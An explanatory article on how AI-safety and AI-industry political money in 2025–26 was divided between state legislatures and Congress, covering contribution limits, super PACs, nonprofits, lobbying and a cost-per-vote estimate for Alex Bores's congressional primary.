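# State versus federal targets for AI safety political spending

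## State and federal power over AI, and the legal forms of political money

AI safety political spending is money that people and organizations put into elections and lobbying to strengthen or preserve rules for advanced artificial intelligence. In the United States, it can go toward influencing state legislatures, above all those of California and New York, which have passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models, or toward influencing Congress, which could write national rules and could also cancel state laws. The opposing money, most of it from technology companies and their investors, can also go to either level. By August 2026, AI-focused political committees had spent $55.5 million on that year's federal races, as Jenkins reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026), and more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state races.

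What a dollar can achieve at either level depends on who holds power there, and on what the law allows a dollar to do.

### Who can make binding rules

A state legislature does not need permission from Congress to regulate companies that do business in the state. It passes a bill, the governor signs or vetoes it, and if it becomes law, the state's attorney general or an agency enforces it. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which covers practically every sizable AI developer. The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but an agency can bind a private company only where Congress has given it the authority, as with export controls on advanced chips. The president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, but Congress can override one through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution.

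States moved first on AI partly because they can pass laws more easily than Congress can. In most states one party holds both chambers and the governorship, and a simple majority can usually pass a bill. Jenkins describes three years in which states led on AI regulation while President Donald Trump pressed for a federal framework and for preemption of "cumbersome" state laws. Frontier AI laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

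### Where a bill can die

| Chamber | Seats | Term | Votes to pass a bill | Votes to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Assembly | 80 | 2 years | 41 | 54 |
| California Senate | 40 | 4 years | 21 | 27 |
| New York Assembly | 150 | 2 years | 76 | 100 |
| New York Senate | 63 | 2 years | 32 | 42 |
| US House | 435 | 2 years | 218 | 290 |
| US Senate | 100 | 6 years | 51, usually after 60 to end debate | 67 |

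(The figures for Congress assume that every member votes.)

An ordinary bill therefore needs 62 legislators and a governor in California, 108 and a governor in New York, and in practice 278 and a president in Washington. These counts slightly overstate the states' advantage, because some state districts are large. A California state senator represents nearly a million people, more than a member of the US House does.

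In Congress, a bill goes first to a committee, whose chair can block it by never scheduling a vote. Most bills never leave committee. In the House, the majority's leaders then decide whether the remaining bills reach the floor. In the Senate, any member can prolong debate, and ending it takes 60 votes. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president can still veto it.

Because of the 60-vote threshold, 41 senators can block either a federal safety law or a law that preempts the states. A donor who mainly wants to protect state laws therefore needs the support of far fewer senators than one who wants a new federal statute. There are two ways around the threshold, and supporters of preemption have tried both. One is a budget procedure called reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority if its contents bear on spending or revenue. The other is to add a short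 AI clause to a bill that Congress feels it must pass, such as the annual defense authorization, which few members will vote down over a single provision.

California's bills pass through a policy committee and, if they cost the state money, an appropriations committee. The appropriations committee is the greater danger to a bill, because it places expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decides hundreds of them in one rapid hearing, with little or no public explanation. A bill that gets through goes to a floor vote, repeats the process in the other chamber, and returns to the first chamber for agreement on any changes. It then goes to the governor, whose veto is close to final because the legislature has not overridden one in more than four decades. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in 2024.

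In New York, the Assembly speaker and the Senate majority leader largely control which bills get a floor vote. The governor gains leverage after a bill passes. Months can go by before the bill is delivered to the governor, and governors use that time to bargain for "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to pass the following year in exchange for a signature. The RAISE Act cleared the legislature in June 2025 but did not become law until that December. Advocates therefore have reason to keep spending after the floor vote.

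California has one further route that both New York and Congress lack. Its voters can enact statutes directly by ballot initiative.

### Direct contributions

The oldest form of political money is the direct contribution, a gift to a candidate's own campaign. US citizens and permanent residents may give, but other foreign nationals may not contribute to federal or state races. Campaigns report their larger donors by name, and contributions are not tax-deductible.

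An individual can give a federal candidate only $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). Primary and general elections count separately, so one person could give a House candidate $7,000 over the cycle, which ended on 3 November 2026 according to Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). The commission adjusts the limit for inflation in odd-numbered years, so a new limit is due in early 2027.

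Corporations may not give to federal candidates, but many states let them give to state candidates. This difference shapes how technology companies spend money on politics. Meta, for example, runs a federal political action committee (PAC), which pools voluntary donations and makes capped contributions to candidates. Meta also gives corporate money directly to state candidates where the law permits, and it has set up two other organizations to back state candidates who share its policy priorities.

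California's contribution limit is higher than the federal one. The California Fair Political Practices Commission's *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings* lists a limit of $5,900 per election to a state Assembly or Senate candidate from an individual, a business or an ordinary PAC. Political parties may give without limit. The limit for a candidate for governor is $39,200, which is relevant given the finality of the governor's veto.

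New York's limits are lower. *2026 Contribution Limits for New York State*, Hamilton County's copy of the state schedule, lists limits of $5,000 per contest for a state Senate candidate, $3,000 for an Assembly candidate and $9,000 for governor. Relatives of a candidate may give more. A corporation may give only $5,000 a year in total to all New York candidates and committees, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' survey *State Limits on Contributions to Candidates* (2025).

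NCSL lists five states (Alabama, Nebraska, Oregon, Utah and Virginia) that placed no limit on contributions from any class of donor for the 2025–26 cycle. Others, including Texas, let individuals give without limit but bar corporate contributions. The Nebraska Accountability and Disclosure Commission's *Candidate Committee Treasurer's Guide* forbids anonymous gifts, currency above $50 and money from certain lottery contractors, and a campaign must name anyone who gives more than $250 in a year. Within those rules, a donor can legally give a single legislative candidate a million dollars. Senator Jane Raybould tried to change this in 2026 with a bill that would have aligned "state limits with those for federal candidates", according to her *Introducer's Statement of Intent* (2026). The bill failed on 17 April, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

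| Race, 2025–26 | One person, per election | Primary plus general | Corporate gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House | $3,500 | $7,000 | Banned |
| California Assembly or Senate | $5,900 | $11,800 | Same limit as a person |
| New York Senate | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 a year across all candidates and committees |
| New York Assembly | $3,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 a year across all candidates and committees |
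| Nebraska Legislature | None | None | No limit |

Where contributions are limited, direct giving grows by adding donors. Fifty people who each give a House candidate the maximum supply $350,000. A dollar given to a campaign also goes further than one spent by an outside group, because federal law entitles candidates to a broadcaster's lowest advertising rate in the weeks before an election, while outside groups pay what the station charges them. The campaign can also spend the money on staff or travel if it needs those more. Still, one person's contribution is rarely decisive. In California, the maximum gift to an Assembly candidate is $5,900, less than one percent of the state's voluntary spending ceiling of $784,000 for the primary.

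### Independent expenditures and super PACs

Donors who want to spend more than contribution limits allow usually turn to independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any campaign. They usually do this through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two federal court decisions in 2010, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org*, allowed this, reasoning that independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate in the way a contribution might.

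Individuals, unions and corporations may all give to a super PAC, although companies with federal contracts may not do so for federal races. California has an equivalent, because its Fair Political Practices Commission sets no limit on gifts to a committee as long as the money does not go to state candidates. Gifts to ballot measure committees are also unlimited. None of these gifts is tax-deductible.

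Leading the Future, the largest AI industry super PAC network, spent $8 million, by Jenkins's account, to defeat Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, in a 2026 congressional primary. That is more than two thousand times the most that one person could give to a candidate's campaign in that primary.

Super PACs must disclose their spending and every donor who gives more than $200, according to the Institute for Free Speech's *Campaign Finance Fact Sheet for Journalists* (2017). If a donor is an organization, the report lists the organization's name, but the people who funded it may remain unknown.

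### Nonprofits and the tax on giving

That organization is often a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after its paragraph in the tax code. It may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not its primary activity. The IRS has never set a percentage, but lawyers commonly advise staying below half. Individuals and corporations can give any amount, and the group does not have to publish a list of its donors. But it must report its independent expenditures and the donors who gave for that purpose, and some states, including California, require more disclosure. One example is Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the center of the main network for stronger AI safeguards. The AI company Anthropic is publicly known to have funded it, and an affiliated super PAC handles much of its election spending.

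A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity, the form that most AI safety research groups take. It may not support or oppose any candidate, but it may do some lobbying. Under the test that many charities choose, the lobbying limit is 20 percent of a small budget and never exceeds $1 million a year. Private foundations face tighter restrictions because they pay a penalty tax on money earmarked for lobbying or spent to influence an election. As a result, much of the institutional money in AI safety cannot be used for political spending that is open to individual donors.

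In exchange for these restrictions, gifts to a 501(c)(3) are tax-deductible. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not. Under the federal rules in force since January 2026, a donor who itemizes deductions gets no benefit from gifts up to 0.5 percent of adjusted gross income, and the deduction saves a top-bracket donor at most 35 cents on the dollar. For a gift *G*, an income *A* and a rate *r*, the true cost of giving to a charity is

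*G* − *r* × (*G* − 0.005*A*).

A donor with an income of $2 million might give $100,000 to charity and make no other charitable gifts that year. The first $10,000 saves no tax and the remaining $90,000 saves $31,500, so the gift costs the donor $68,500. For the same $68,500, the donor could instead fund a 501(c)(4), a super PAC or a set of campaigns. Political giving therefore has to do about 1.46 times as much good per dollar received to beat the charitable gift. This disadvantage is modest compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of what political money achieves. State income tax deductions can make the disadvantage larger, but it almost disappears for people who take the standard deduction, because they can deduct very little.

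Donors who give appreciated stock, such as shares in AI companies, to a campaign or a super PAC owe tax on the gain as if they had sold it. If they give the stock to a charity instead, they avoid that tax and can usually deduct the stock's full market value.

### Lobbying

Election money affects who holds office, while lobbying tries to persuade the people who already hold it. Lobbying can influence steps that an election cannot, such as the wording of an amendment or a governor's decision in the last week before a deadline. Any person, company or nonprofit may lobby and spend any amount on it, subject to the limits on charities. Since the 1990s, businesses have not been able to deduct the cost of lobbying Congress or state legislatures. Donors who pay for lobbying through a 501(c)(4) cannot deduct their donations either.

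Federal law requires lobbyists above modest thresholds to register and to file quarterly reports on what they earned or spent, the bills and issues they worked on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. California and New York keep their own registers, with different schedules and definitions, which makes totals hard to compare across levels of government. A federal report will show that a company lobbied the Senate on an AI bill, but it need not show whether the company supported or opposed the bill, or which senators its lobbyists met.

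## How industry and safety groups divided their money between levels

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2025–26 cycle, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, the writer Molly White's tracker. There appears to be no post-election total for state races. The best substitute is Jenkins's August count, which put the states' share of the AI money at a little over a quarter.

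Few of the networks were close to that average. Technology companies and investors paid for one network that focuses mainly on Congress and a separate group of committees that work only on state races. Almost all of the safety groups' traceable election money went to congressional races.

### Leading the Future

The largest network started in August 2025 and took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Donors build a very large fund, then use it to punish candidates who favor regulations the industry dislikes and to reward allies and possible allies in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

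Leading the Future, the parent committee, collects most of the money. Think Big spends it on races involving Democrats, and American Mission spends it on Republicans. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centers in mid-October 2026. Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), runs issue campaigns.

Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million in disclosed contributions listed in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's tracker. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million between them.

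In April the network announced a much higher figure, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the $59 million difference may be money that Build American AI raised, and some may be pledges that donors had not yet paid. The public record does not confirm either explanation.

Think Big spent $19.7 million and American Mission $16.3 million on federal races through 11 November, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*. That count excludes Building the Future, which spent another $2.5 million by Citation Needed's tally, so the network's federal total is about $38.5 million. Half of the money supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and the remaining 22 percent opposed Alex Bores, the Democrat who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

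The network spent most of this in primaries. It put about $10 million into the general election, by Stan's account, mostly in safe seats, and ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank. That balance could pay for campaigns in 2027 or 2028.

Leading the Future concentrates on Congress because only Congress can pass the national AI framework it wants. Its spokesperson Jesse Hunt told Jenkins that such a framework should govern AI, and that states acting one at a time would struggle to combine protection with innovation. NOTUS reports that the network promised to support candidates of either party who commit to a national framework, which in practice means blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws. A single federal law of that kind would spare the industry separate fights in fifty state legislatures.

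The network also told NOTUS that it would work at both levels. It endorsed 18 Republicans running for the state legislatures of Texas, Florida, Georgia, Arizona, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Mississippi and Utah. None of them ran in California or New York, the two states with the best-known frontier AI laws. The network also pledged $5 million to help Representative Byron Donalds become governor of Florida and spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, a candidate for governor of Kansas.

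The network spent $5.8 million on those two governor's races, or about 13 percent of its known election spending. The true share could be higher. Of the $80.8 million in disclosed contributions, about $38.5 million went to federal races and a little over $20 million was left at the end. The other $22 million or so had to cover staff, consultants and polling as well as any contributions to state committees, so the super PACs could have sent at most roughly that amount to the states. That limit does not include Build American AI's money.

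Spending on a federal race can also be a way to influence state legislators. Bores was a member of the New York Assembly when he ran for Congress, and an early ad against him attacked the "patchwork" of state rules that laws like his would create. As White said in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), one more junior member of Congress would have had little effect on federal AI policy. She thought the spending was largely a message to other candidates who might support or oppose stricter rules. State legislators who hope to run for Congress are among those most likely to notice. On that reading, some of the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores bought influence in state capitols, although every ledger lists it as federal.

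### Meta's committees and California Leads

Meta put its super PAC money into state politics. In September 2025 it announced the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC supporting state candidates of both parties. It had already set up a California committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California). It added two more in early 2026: Forge the Future, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats.

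News reports put Meta's state election effort at $65 million but differ on how many committees share the money. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, which follows a *New York Times* report, divides it among all four. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) assigns it to only two. That matches *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, which lists $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for META California. The tracker also lists a $1.37 million gift from Meta to Forge the Future in February, but the total is close to $65 million either way.

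Meta says it chose the states because AI laws are passing there. Quartz (2025) notes that 38 states had adopted new AI laws in 2025 by the time of the announcement. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" and called state lawmakers "uniquely positioned" to keep the country ahead in technology. The Decoder also cites cost, since state races are cheap enough for $65 million to go a long way.

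Like Meta, Leading the Future objects to a patchwork of state laws, but it directs its spending at Congress, while Meta focuses on state legislatures. The two approaches complement each other for the industry. If Congress overrides the states, Leading the Future's spending will have achieved its aim, and if Congress remains deadlocked, Meta will have allies in the legislatures that keep writing the rules.

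Meta's committees started small. Forge the Future began in Texas, where Meta is building three data centers, and Making Our Tomorrow began with four legislative races in Illinois. In March the Illinois committee reported spending in rounds of $47,000 to $66,000, each split among the four races. By 22 June the tracker had recorded only $1.9 million in spending by all of Meta's committees, and it listed the two large ones as dormant. But the tracker uses federal, Texas and Illinois filings, so it would not include money that a committee reported only in California.

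Much of the political spending that California's records show for Meta in 2025 was money set aside for 2026. The company spent nearly $30 million in 2025 to influence the state's politics, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), and more than $25 million of that went to 44 committees. The largest share, $20 million, went to Meta's own committee, CalMatters reports. Technology companies together spent $39 million in the state in 2025, about as much as the oil and gas industry, although this figure includes lobbying and gifts to nonprofits.

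Meta also gave $5 million to California Leads, a super PAC that received another $5 million from Google. Its only other funder was SV Angel, Ron Conway's venture capital firm. Conway also gave $500,000 to Leading the Future. California Leads had more than $9.5 million left at the end of 2025.

California Leads works only on races for the state legislature. Simple News Channel's *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026), a repost of a *Politico* article, reports that the group says its funders do not choose candidates or shape its strategy. Meta, by contrast, did not rule out entering the race for governor through its own committees. The company said its California money would help candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry." Neither Meta nor Google answered Jenkins's request for comment.

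### Public First

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, announced Public First in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Like Leading the Future, it has a separate super PAC for each party. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third, also called Public First, is bipartisan. The 501(c)(4) Public First Action is the parent of all three.

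Public First Action set out to raise $50 million. In June 2026 it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Its organizers credited a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favor regulation. Apart from $20 million from Anthropic, the group has not explained where most of the money came from.

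The super PACs are required to disclose more. Citation Needed's *Public First*, which predates the election, lists their outside contributions at $12.9 million. Anthropic employees gave about $3.2 million of that, and Public First Action gave much of the rest. The largest individual donors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave $1 million, and Peter Lofgren, a member of its technical staff, who gave just under $1 million.

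PaidForPolitics counted $18.9 million in spending on federal races by Jobs and Democracy through 11 November and $7.9 million by Defending Our Values, for a total of $26.8 million. Bores accounted for $15 million of that, or 56 percent. The next largest sums, about $1.5 million each, supported Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican running for the House in Texas.

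In February, Public First planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties in state and federal races, as Wilkins reported in *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations* (2026). Citation Needed's pre-election count showed independent expenditures in only 14 federal races. Public First may have reached its goal if it counted endorsements and issue ads, which praise or criticize a politician without telling people how to vote. In July it promised $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress, but Defending Our Values reported only $7.9 million for the entire cycle, so at least $7 million of the promised money was spent in some other form or not at all.

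The group thinks both states and the federal government should regulate. It supports the work of state and local legislatures and "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards." Because Congress could override state laws, the group can defend them by spending in Washington. It followed the same logic in the Florida governor's race, running ads for Donalds that cited his apparent opposition to federal preemption, even though Leading the Future was also supporting him.

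Public First's other known state activity also concerned high executive offices. It ran a six-figure issue ad in Tennessee for Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor. The ad praised her federal bills, including one that would write President Trump's call for a national AI framework into law. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* reports that the group also sent a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. The two state offices are sensible targets because governors sign AI bills and attorneys general enforce them, but the questionnaire did not go to candidates for state legislatures, which wrote SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

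### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the second gift on 21 July that neither could be used to elect or defeat candidates at any level of government. If the $80 million total Public First Action reported in June was accurate, the second gift raised it to about $100 million.

The restriction became public only after the first gift had been widely reported, and many news outlets had assumed the money would pay for election ads. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* says that a reporter asked the company whether the gift complied with the federal ban on political contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had barred the money from being used to influence federal elections. The July statement also covered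 state and local races, which the federal ban does not. A state campaign therefore cannot use Anthropic's money to elect legislators, but Public First Action could use it to lobby them or to advertise for a bill.

The gifts can still help with elections indirectly. When Anthropic's money pays for staff, research and issue ads, it frees other donors' unrestricted money for campaigns. The gifts also raise the amount the group can safely spend on elections, since the customary ceiling on a 501(c)(4)'s election spending is half of its total spending. If Public First Action spends $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections without reaching that ceiling.

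Issue ads can also closely resemble election ads. One Public First Action ad told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urged them to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer explains that the tax authorities do not necessarily count such an ad as political activity, because it does not tell anyone how to vote.

Anthropic's employees can give their own money to elections. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) notes that Amodei's $1 million went to the Public First super PAC, which can use it for or against candidates. The company also has a conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, which had given federal campaigns $62,000, compared with $893,000 from Google's PAC, $859,000 from Amazon's and $587,000 from Microsoft's. Direct contributions were therefore a minor part of AI money at the federal level.

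### The missing safety committee for state races

Neither Jenkins's account of AI money in state elections nor the trackers mention a safety-funded committee devoted to state races. They could have missed a small committee registered only at the state level in California or New York, but nothing on the safety side resembles Meta's committees or California Leads.

The smaller groups that favor regulation also started with federal races. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with support from union members, AI safety researchers and current and former OpenAI employees. Its known spending was $285,000, all for Bores. You Can Push Back, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen started, spent $3.3 million on the same race. Larsen also has a committee that works only on the California legislature, but the *Politico* article groups it with the technology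 industry's other ventures in the state and doesn't describe it as a safety effort.

New York's legislature also attracted little AI money. It is not among the eight states that Jenkins lists as receiving most of the state-level AI money: Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas. The big fight over a state AI law in New York took place in a congressional primary.

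### State and federal shares compared

| Network | Money raised or committed | Federal races | State races | State share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million by its own account; $80.8 million in federal filings | $38.5 million | $5.8 million for two governor's races, plus issue ads of unknown cost | About 13 percent of the known total |
| Meta's four committees | $65 million | None found | Up to $65 million; final spending unknown | All |
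| California Leads | Just over $10 million | None | Up to $10 million; final spending unknown | All |
| Public First | $80 million by June, by its own account; $20 million more from Anthropic in July | $26.8 million | Ads for at least two candidates for governor; no total | Unknown, apparently small |
| You Can Push Back and Guardrails Alliance | No total found | $3.6 million | None found | None found |

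The two sides spent fairly similar amounts on federal races, with $38.5 million from the industry network and about $30.4 million from groups that favor regulation. In state races, the industry had pledged, spent or set aside roughly $81 million, while the safety groups' known spending may not have reached $1 million. Federal totals alone therefore understate the gap between the two sides.

The share of the industry's election money that went to state elections depends on how much of its state money it spent. The share was about two-thirds if Meta and California Leads spent everything they had, and about a third if state spending stopped at the $20 million that Jenkins reported in August. Even the lower share is well above any visible among safety groups.

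### What scattered state filings hide

Federal spending is easy to add up because one agency collects the reports in one format, and super PACs must report large independent expenditures within a day or two. Adding up state spending requires a separate search in every state, and each state has its own agency, deadlines and definitions. Some states publish certain expenditures only in bulk. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* calls its total "a floor, not a ceiling" for this reason. The state shares in the table are probably too low, and the error is likely to be largest for the industry, which had more money in the states.

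Issue ads can go unreported in both the federal and state disclosure systems. Leading the Future supported its chosen state legislators through "paid awareness campaigns" by Build American AI, which do not appear in state PAC filings. The names of the candidates it helped are available, but not the amounts spent. Public First's ads supporting candidates for governor raise the same problem.

The amounts that groups claim to have raised are also hard to check. By June, Leading the Future and Public First together claimed about $220 million, but their super PACs had received only about $94 million in contributions. The rest may be in nonprofits, or donors may have promised it but not paid. Adding up the committees' filings can also count the same money twice. PaidForPolitics found that the industry's super PACs gave $47 million to other political committees, but much of this was money that Leading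 the Future passed to Think Big and American Mission, which then spent it on candidates. Counting both the transfers and the spending would make the network look almost twice as large as it was.

Even a complete federal filing may not show where the money ended up. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this violated federal disclosure rules. The nonprofits will eventually report their political spending on their tax returns, but those that use the calendar year have until mid-May 2027 to file for 2026 and can extend the deadline to November. Most state legislatures will have finished their 2027 sessions by then.

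## Calculating what a dollar of influence costs

Leading the Future and Public First each put tens of millions of dollars into federal races. From those totals alone, nobody can tell which side changed more policy, or whether the same money would have changed more in Sacramento or Albany. Comparing the two levels takes a measure that fits a seat in a state assembly, a seat in Congress and a bill in either place. A simple one is

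*value per dollar* = (*change in probability* ÷ *dollars spent*) × *policy strength* × *reach* × *survival*

The change in probability is the added chance of winning a seat or passing a bill. Inverting the formula gives the cost per unit of influence, which is the dollars spent divided by the expected policy change they cause.

### What each factor means

A donation's influence on an election is how much it changes the candidate's probability of winning. A donor who gives $1 million to a candidate who was certain to win can claim a victory but has not changed that probability. A super PAC's win rate is therefore nearly useless as evidence of its influence, especially when the super PAC favors safe seats, as Leading the Future did in the general election.

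Policy strength is how much a law improves on what would have existed without it. It can run from 0 for no improvement to 1 for the strongest law under discussion. Scoring a bill this way is fairly direct, but scoring a seat is harder because one legislator rarely decides a vote. A seat's strength is the expected change in law from having a particular person in it instead of the likely alternative, and most of that change may come from writing bills and persuading colleagues. Alex Bores had one of 150 votes in the New York Assembly, but as the RAISE Act's sponsor he contributed far more to its passage than his vote alone.

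Reach is the share of relevant AI development that a law changes, inside or outside the state that passed it. Survival is the expected share of the relevant period that the law stays in force. If that period is the next ten years, and a state law has an even chance of lasting all ten or being preempted by federal law after two, its survival is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6.

A low price per seat does not guarantee a low price per unit of influence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose $100,000 raises a state candidate's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and a congressional candidate's by 1 point, so the state seat looks five times cheaper. Suppose also that the state law has a reach of 0.6 and a survival rate of 0.5, while an equally strong federal law has a reach of 1 and a survival rate of 0.9. Multiplying the percentage-point gain by reach and survival gives 5 × 0.6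 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the state and 1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for Congress, so the state's advantage shrinks from a factor of 5 to about 1.7. If the state law is also only half as strong, its product drops to 0.75 and Congress becomes the better buy. A donor should be indifferent at the survival rate that makes the two products equal.

The factors are not independent, because a stricter state law gives companies more reason to seek preemption, so greater strength can mean lower survival. Some spending also works almost entirely by improving survival. For example, helping to keep 41 senators opposed to a preemption clause protects every state AI law at once, without passing a new one.

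### Neyman's estimate for the Bores campaign

Eric Neyman, an AI safety researcher who also writes about political giving, published a detailed estimate of how much more money it would take to raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. It appeared on 20 October 2025, the day Bores announced his run for Congress in New York's 12th district. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary would decide it. Neyman gave Bores a 20 percent chance of winning.

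Extra votes matter only if the race is close, so Neyman first estimated the chance that Bores would lose narrowly. His rough version assumed that the winning margin was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30 points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin under one point. He then assumed a two-thirds chance that Bores would be one of the top two in such a race and a one-half chance that he would then lose, which comes to 1 in 90 overall. For a better version, Neyman guessed the average vote shares (35 percent for Micah Lasher, 25 for Bores, 15 for Erik Bottcher and 25 for everyone else) and drew random results around them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate shares that add up to 100 percent. Bores lost by less than a point in 1.45 percent of the draws. Based on past primaries, Neyman estimated that about 90,000 people would vote. Since 1,000 votes is 1.1 percent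 of that total, he put the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6 percent.

Next came the price of a vote. Neyman's usual rule for a quiet primary is $100 of advertising per added vote. He tripled it because the district is rich, the race would be well funded and New York advertising is expensive. At $300 each, 1,000 votes cost $300,000 and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 points:

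$300,000 ÷ 1.6 ≈ $190,000 per percentage point.

Money that arrives early also attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. Political operatives had told Neyman that early money is worth two to four times as much as late money. He took the low end because operatives have an incentive to hurry donors. He used a multiplier of 2.5 for launch day, when campaigns announce their first total, and 2 for the rest of 2025. Dividing by these multipliers gives about $75,000 for launch day and $95,000 for the rest of 2025.

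The last step was a discount for the other side's response. Neyman thought that if Bores raised an extra $1 million on launch day, there was an 80 percent chance that the industry super PAC would have entered the race anyway and would now spend $300,000 more. He put the chance that the extra money would draw the super PAC into the race at 5 percent, in which case it would spend $2 million. He counted a super PAC dollar as a quarter as effective as an early campaign dollar, so the expected response would offset 6 percent plus 2.5 percent of the benefit, which he rounded up to 10 percent. That brought the cost to $85,000 per percentage point on launch day and $105,000 later in 2025.

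Small electorates are a large part of why state seats are cheap. Before the adjustments, the gain in win probability per dollar is the chance that one more vote decides the race, divided by the price of a vote. In a state primary with 30,000 voters, the same spread of likely margins and the same $300 price per vote, each vote would be three times as likely to decide the outcome, so a percentage point would cost about $63,000 instead of $190,000.

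The contribution rules also lowered the expected cost of giving the $7,000 maximum. Half of that gift was for the general election, and Bores's campaign had to refund that half if he lost the primary. Neyman put the chance of that at 80 percent, so the second $3,500 had an expected cost of $700. It still counted toward the early fundraising totals, which he estimated provided at least half of a donation's value.

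### How the price moved

By April 2026, two months before the primary, the price had roughly quadrupled. Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) estimates that a $3,500 donation buys about five votes, or $700 each, and adds a little over 0.01 percentage points to the chance of winning. That is close to $350,000 per point. Bores had raised more than expected and outside groups had spent far more, so each new dollar had less effect. The last fundraising report before the primary had also passed, which ended the bonus for early donations. A closer race offset part of the price increase. The estimate implies a chance of just over 2 percent that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes, up from 1.6 percent.

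Neyman had also raised Bores's chance of winning to 30 percent, and thought that Leading the Future's attack ads had helped Bores by bringing him favorable national coverage. If so, the 10 percent discount should have been an increase, at least up to that point. Neyman still did not conclude that the spending was a blunder because, like Molly White, he saw it mainly as a warning to other politicians, which the network could deliver by taking credit for Bores's likely defeat. His contacts in Washington told him that this was working. A calculation for a single seat omits such effects, although they may be worth more than the seat. Encode, an AI policy group, reported that Bores narrowly lost.

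### From a seat to existential risk

To decide whether $85,000 per point was a good price, Neyman estimated how much having Bores in the seat would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. He judged that this risk is 5 percentage points lower if the US government makes generally wise decisions about AI than if it makes generally unwise ones. Congress accounts for perhaps 10 percent of the government's influence, and having Bores there might make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He doubled the result because about half of the benefit might come from other routes, such as a later cabinet post, which he gave a 4 percent chance.

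5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

At $85,000 per percentage point of win probability, 100 points cost $8.5 million, though Neyman noted that spending this much would not guarantee a win. By these estimates, $4.25 million reduces existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, and a $7,000 donation reduces it by about one in six million. He guessed that $8.5 million could otherwise create about ten new careers in AI governance, which he considered worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress.

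| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast in the primary | 90,000 | Data from past primaries |
| Chance of losing by under 1,000 votes | 1.6% | A statistical model fed with guessed vote shares |
| Price of an added vote | $300 | Intuition and experts' casual figures |
| Early-money multiplier | 2 to 2.5 | Operatives' opinions, marked down |
| Discount for opposing spending | 10% | Guesswork, informed by the crypto super PAC Fairshake's spending in 2024 |
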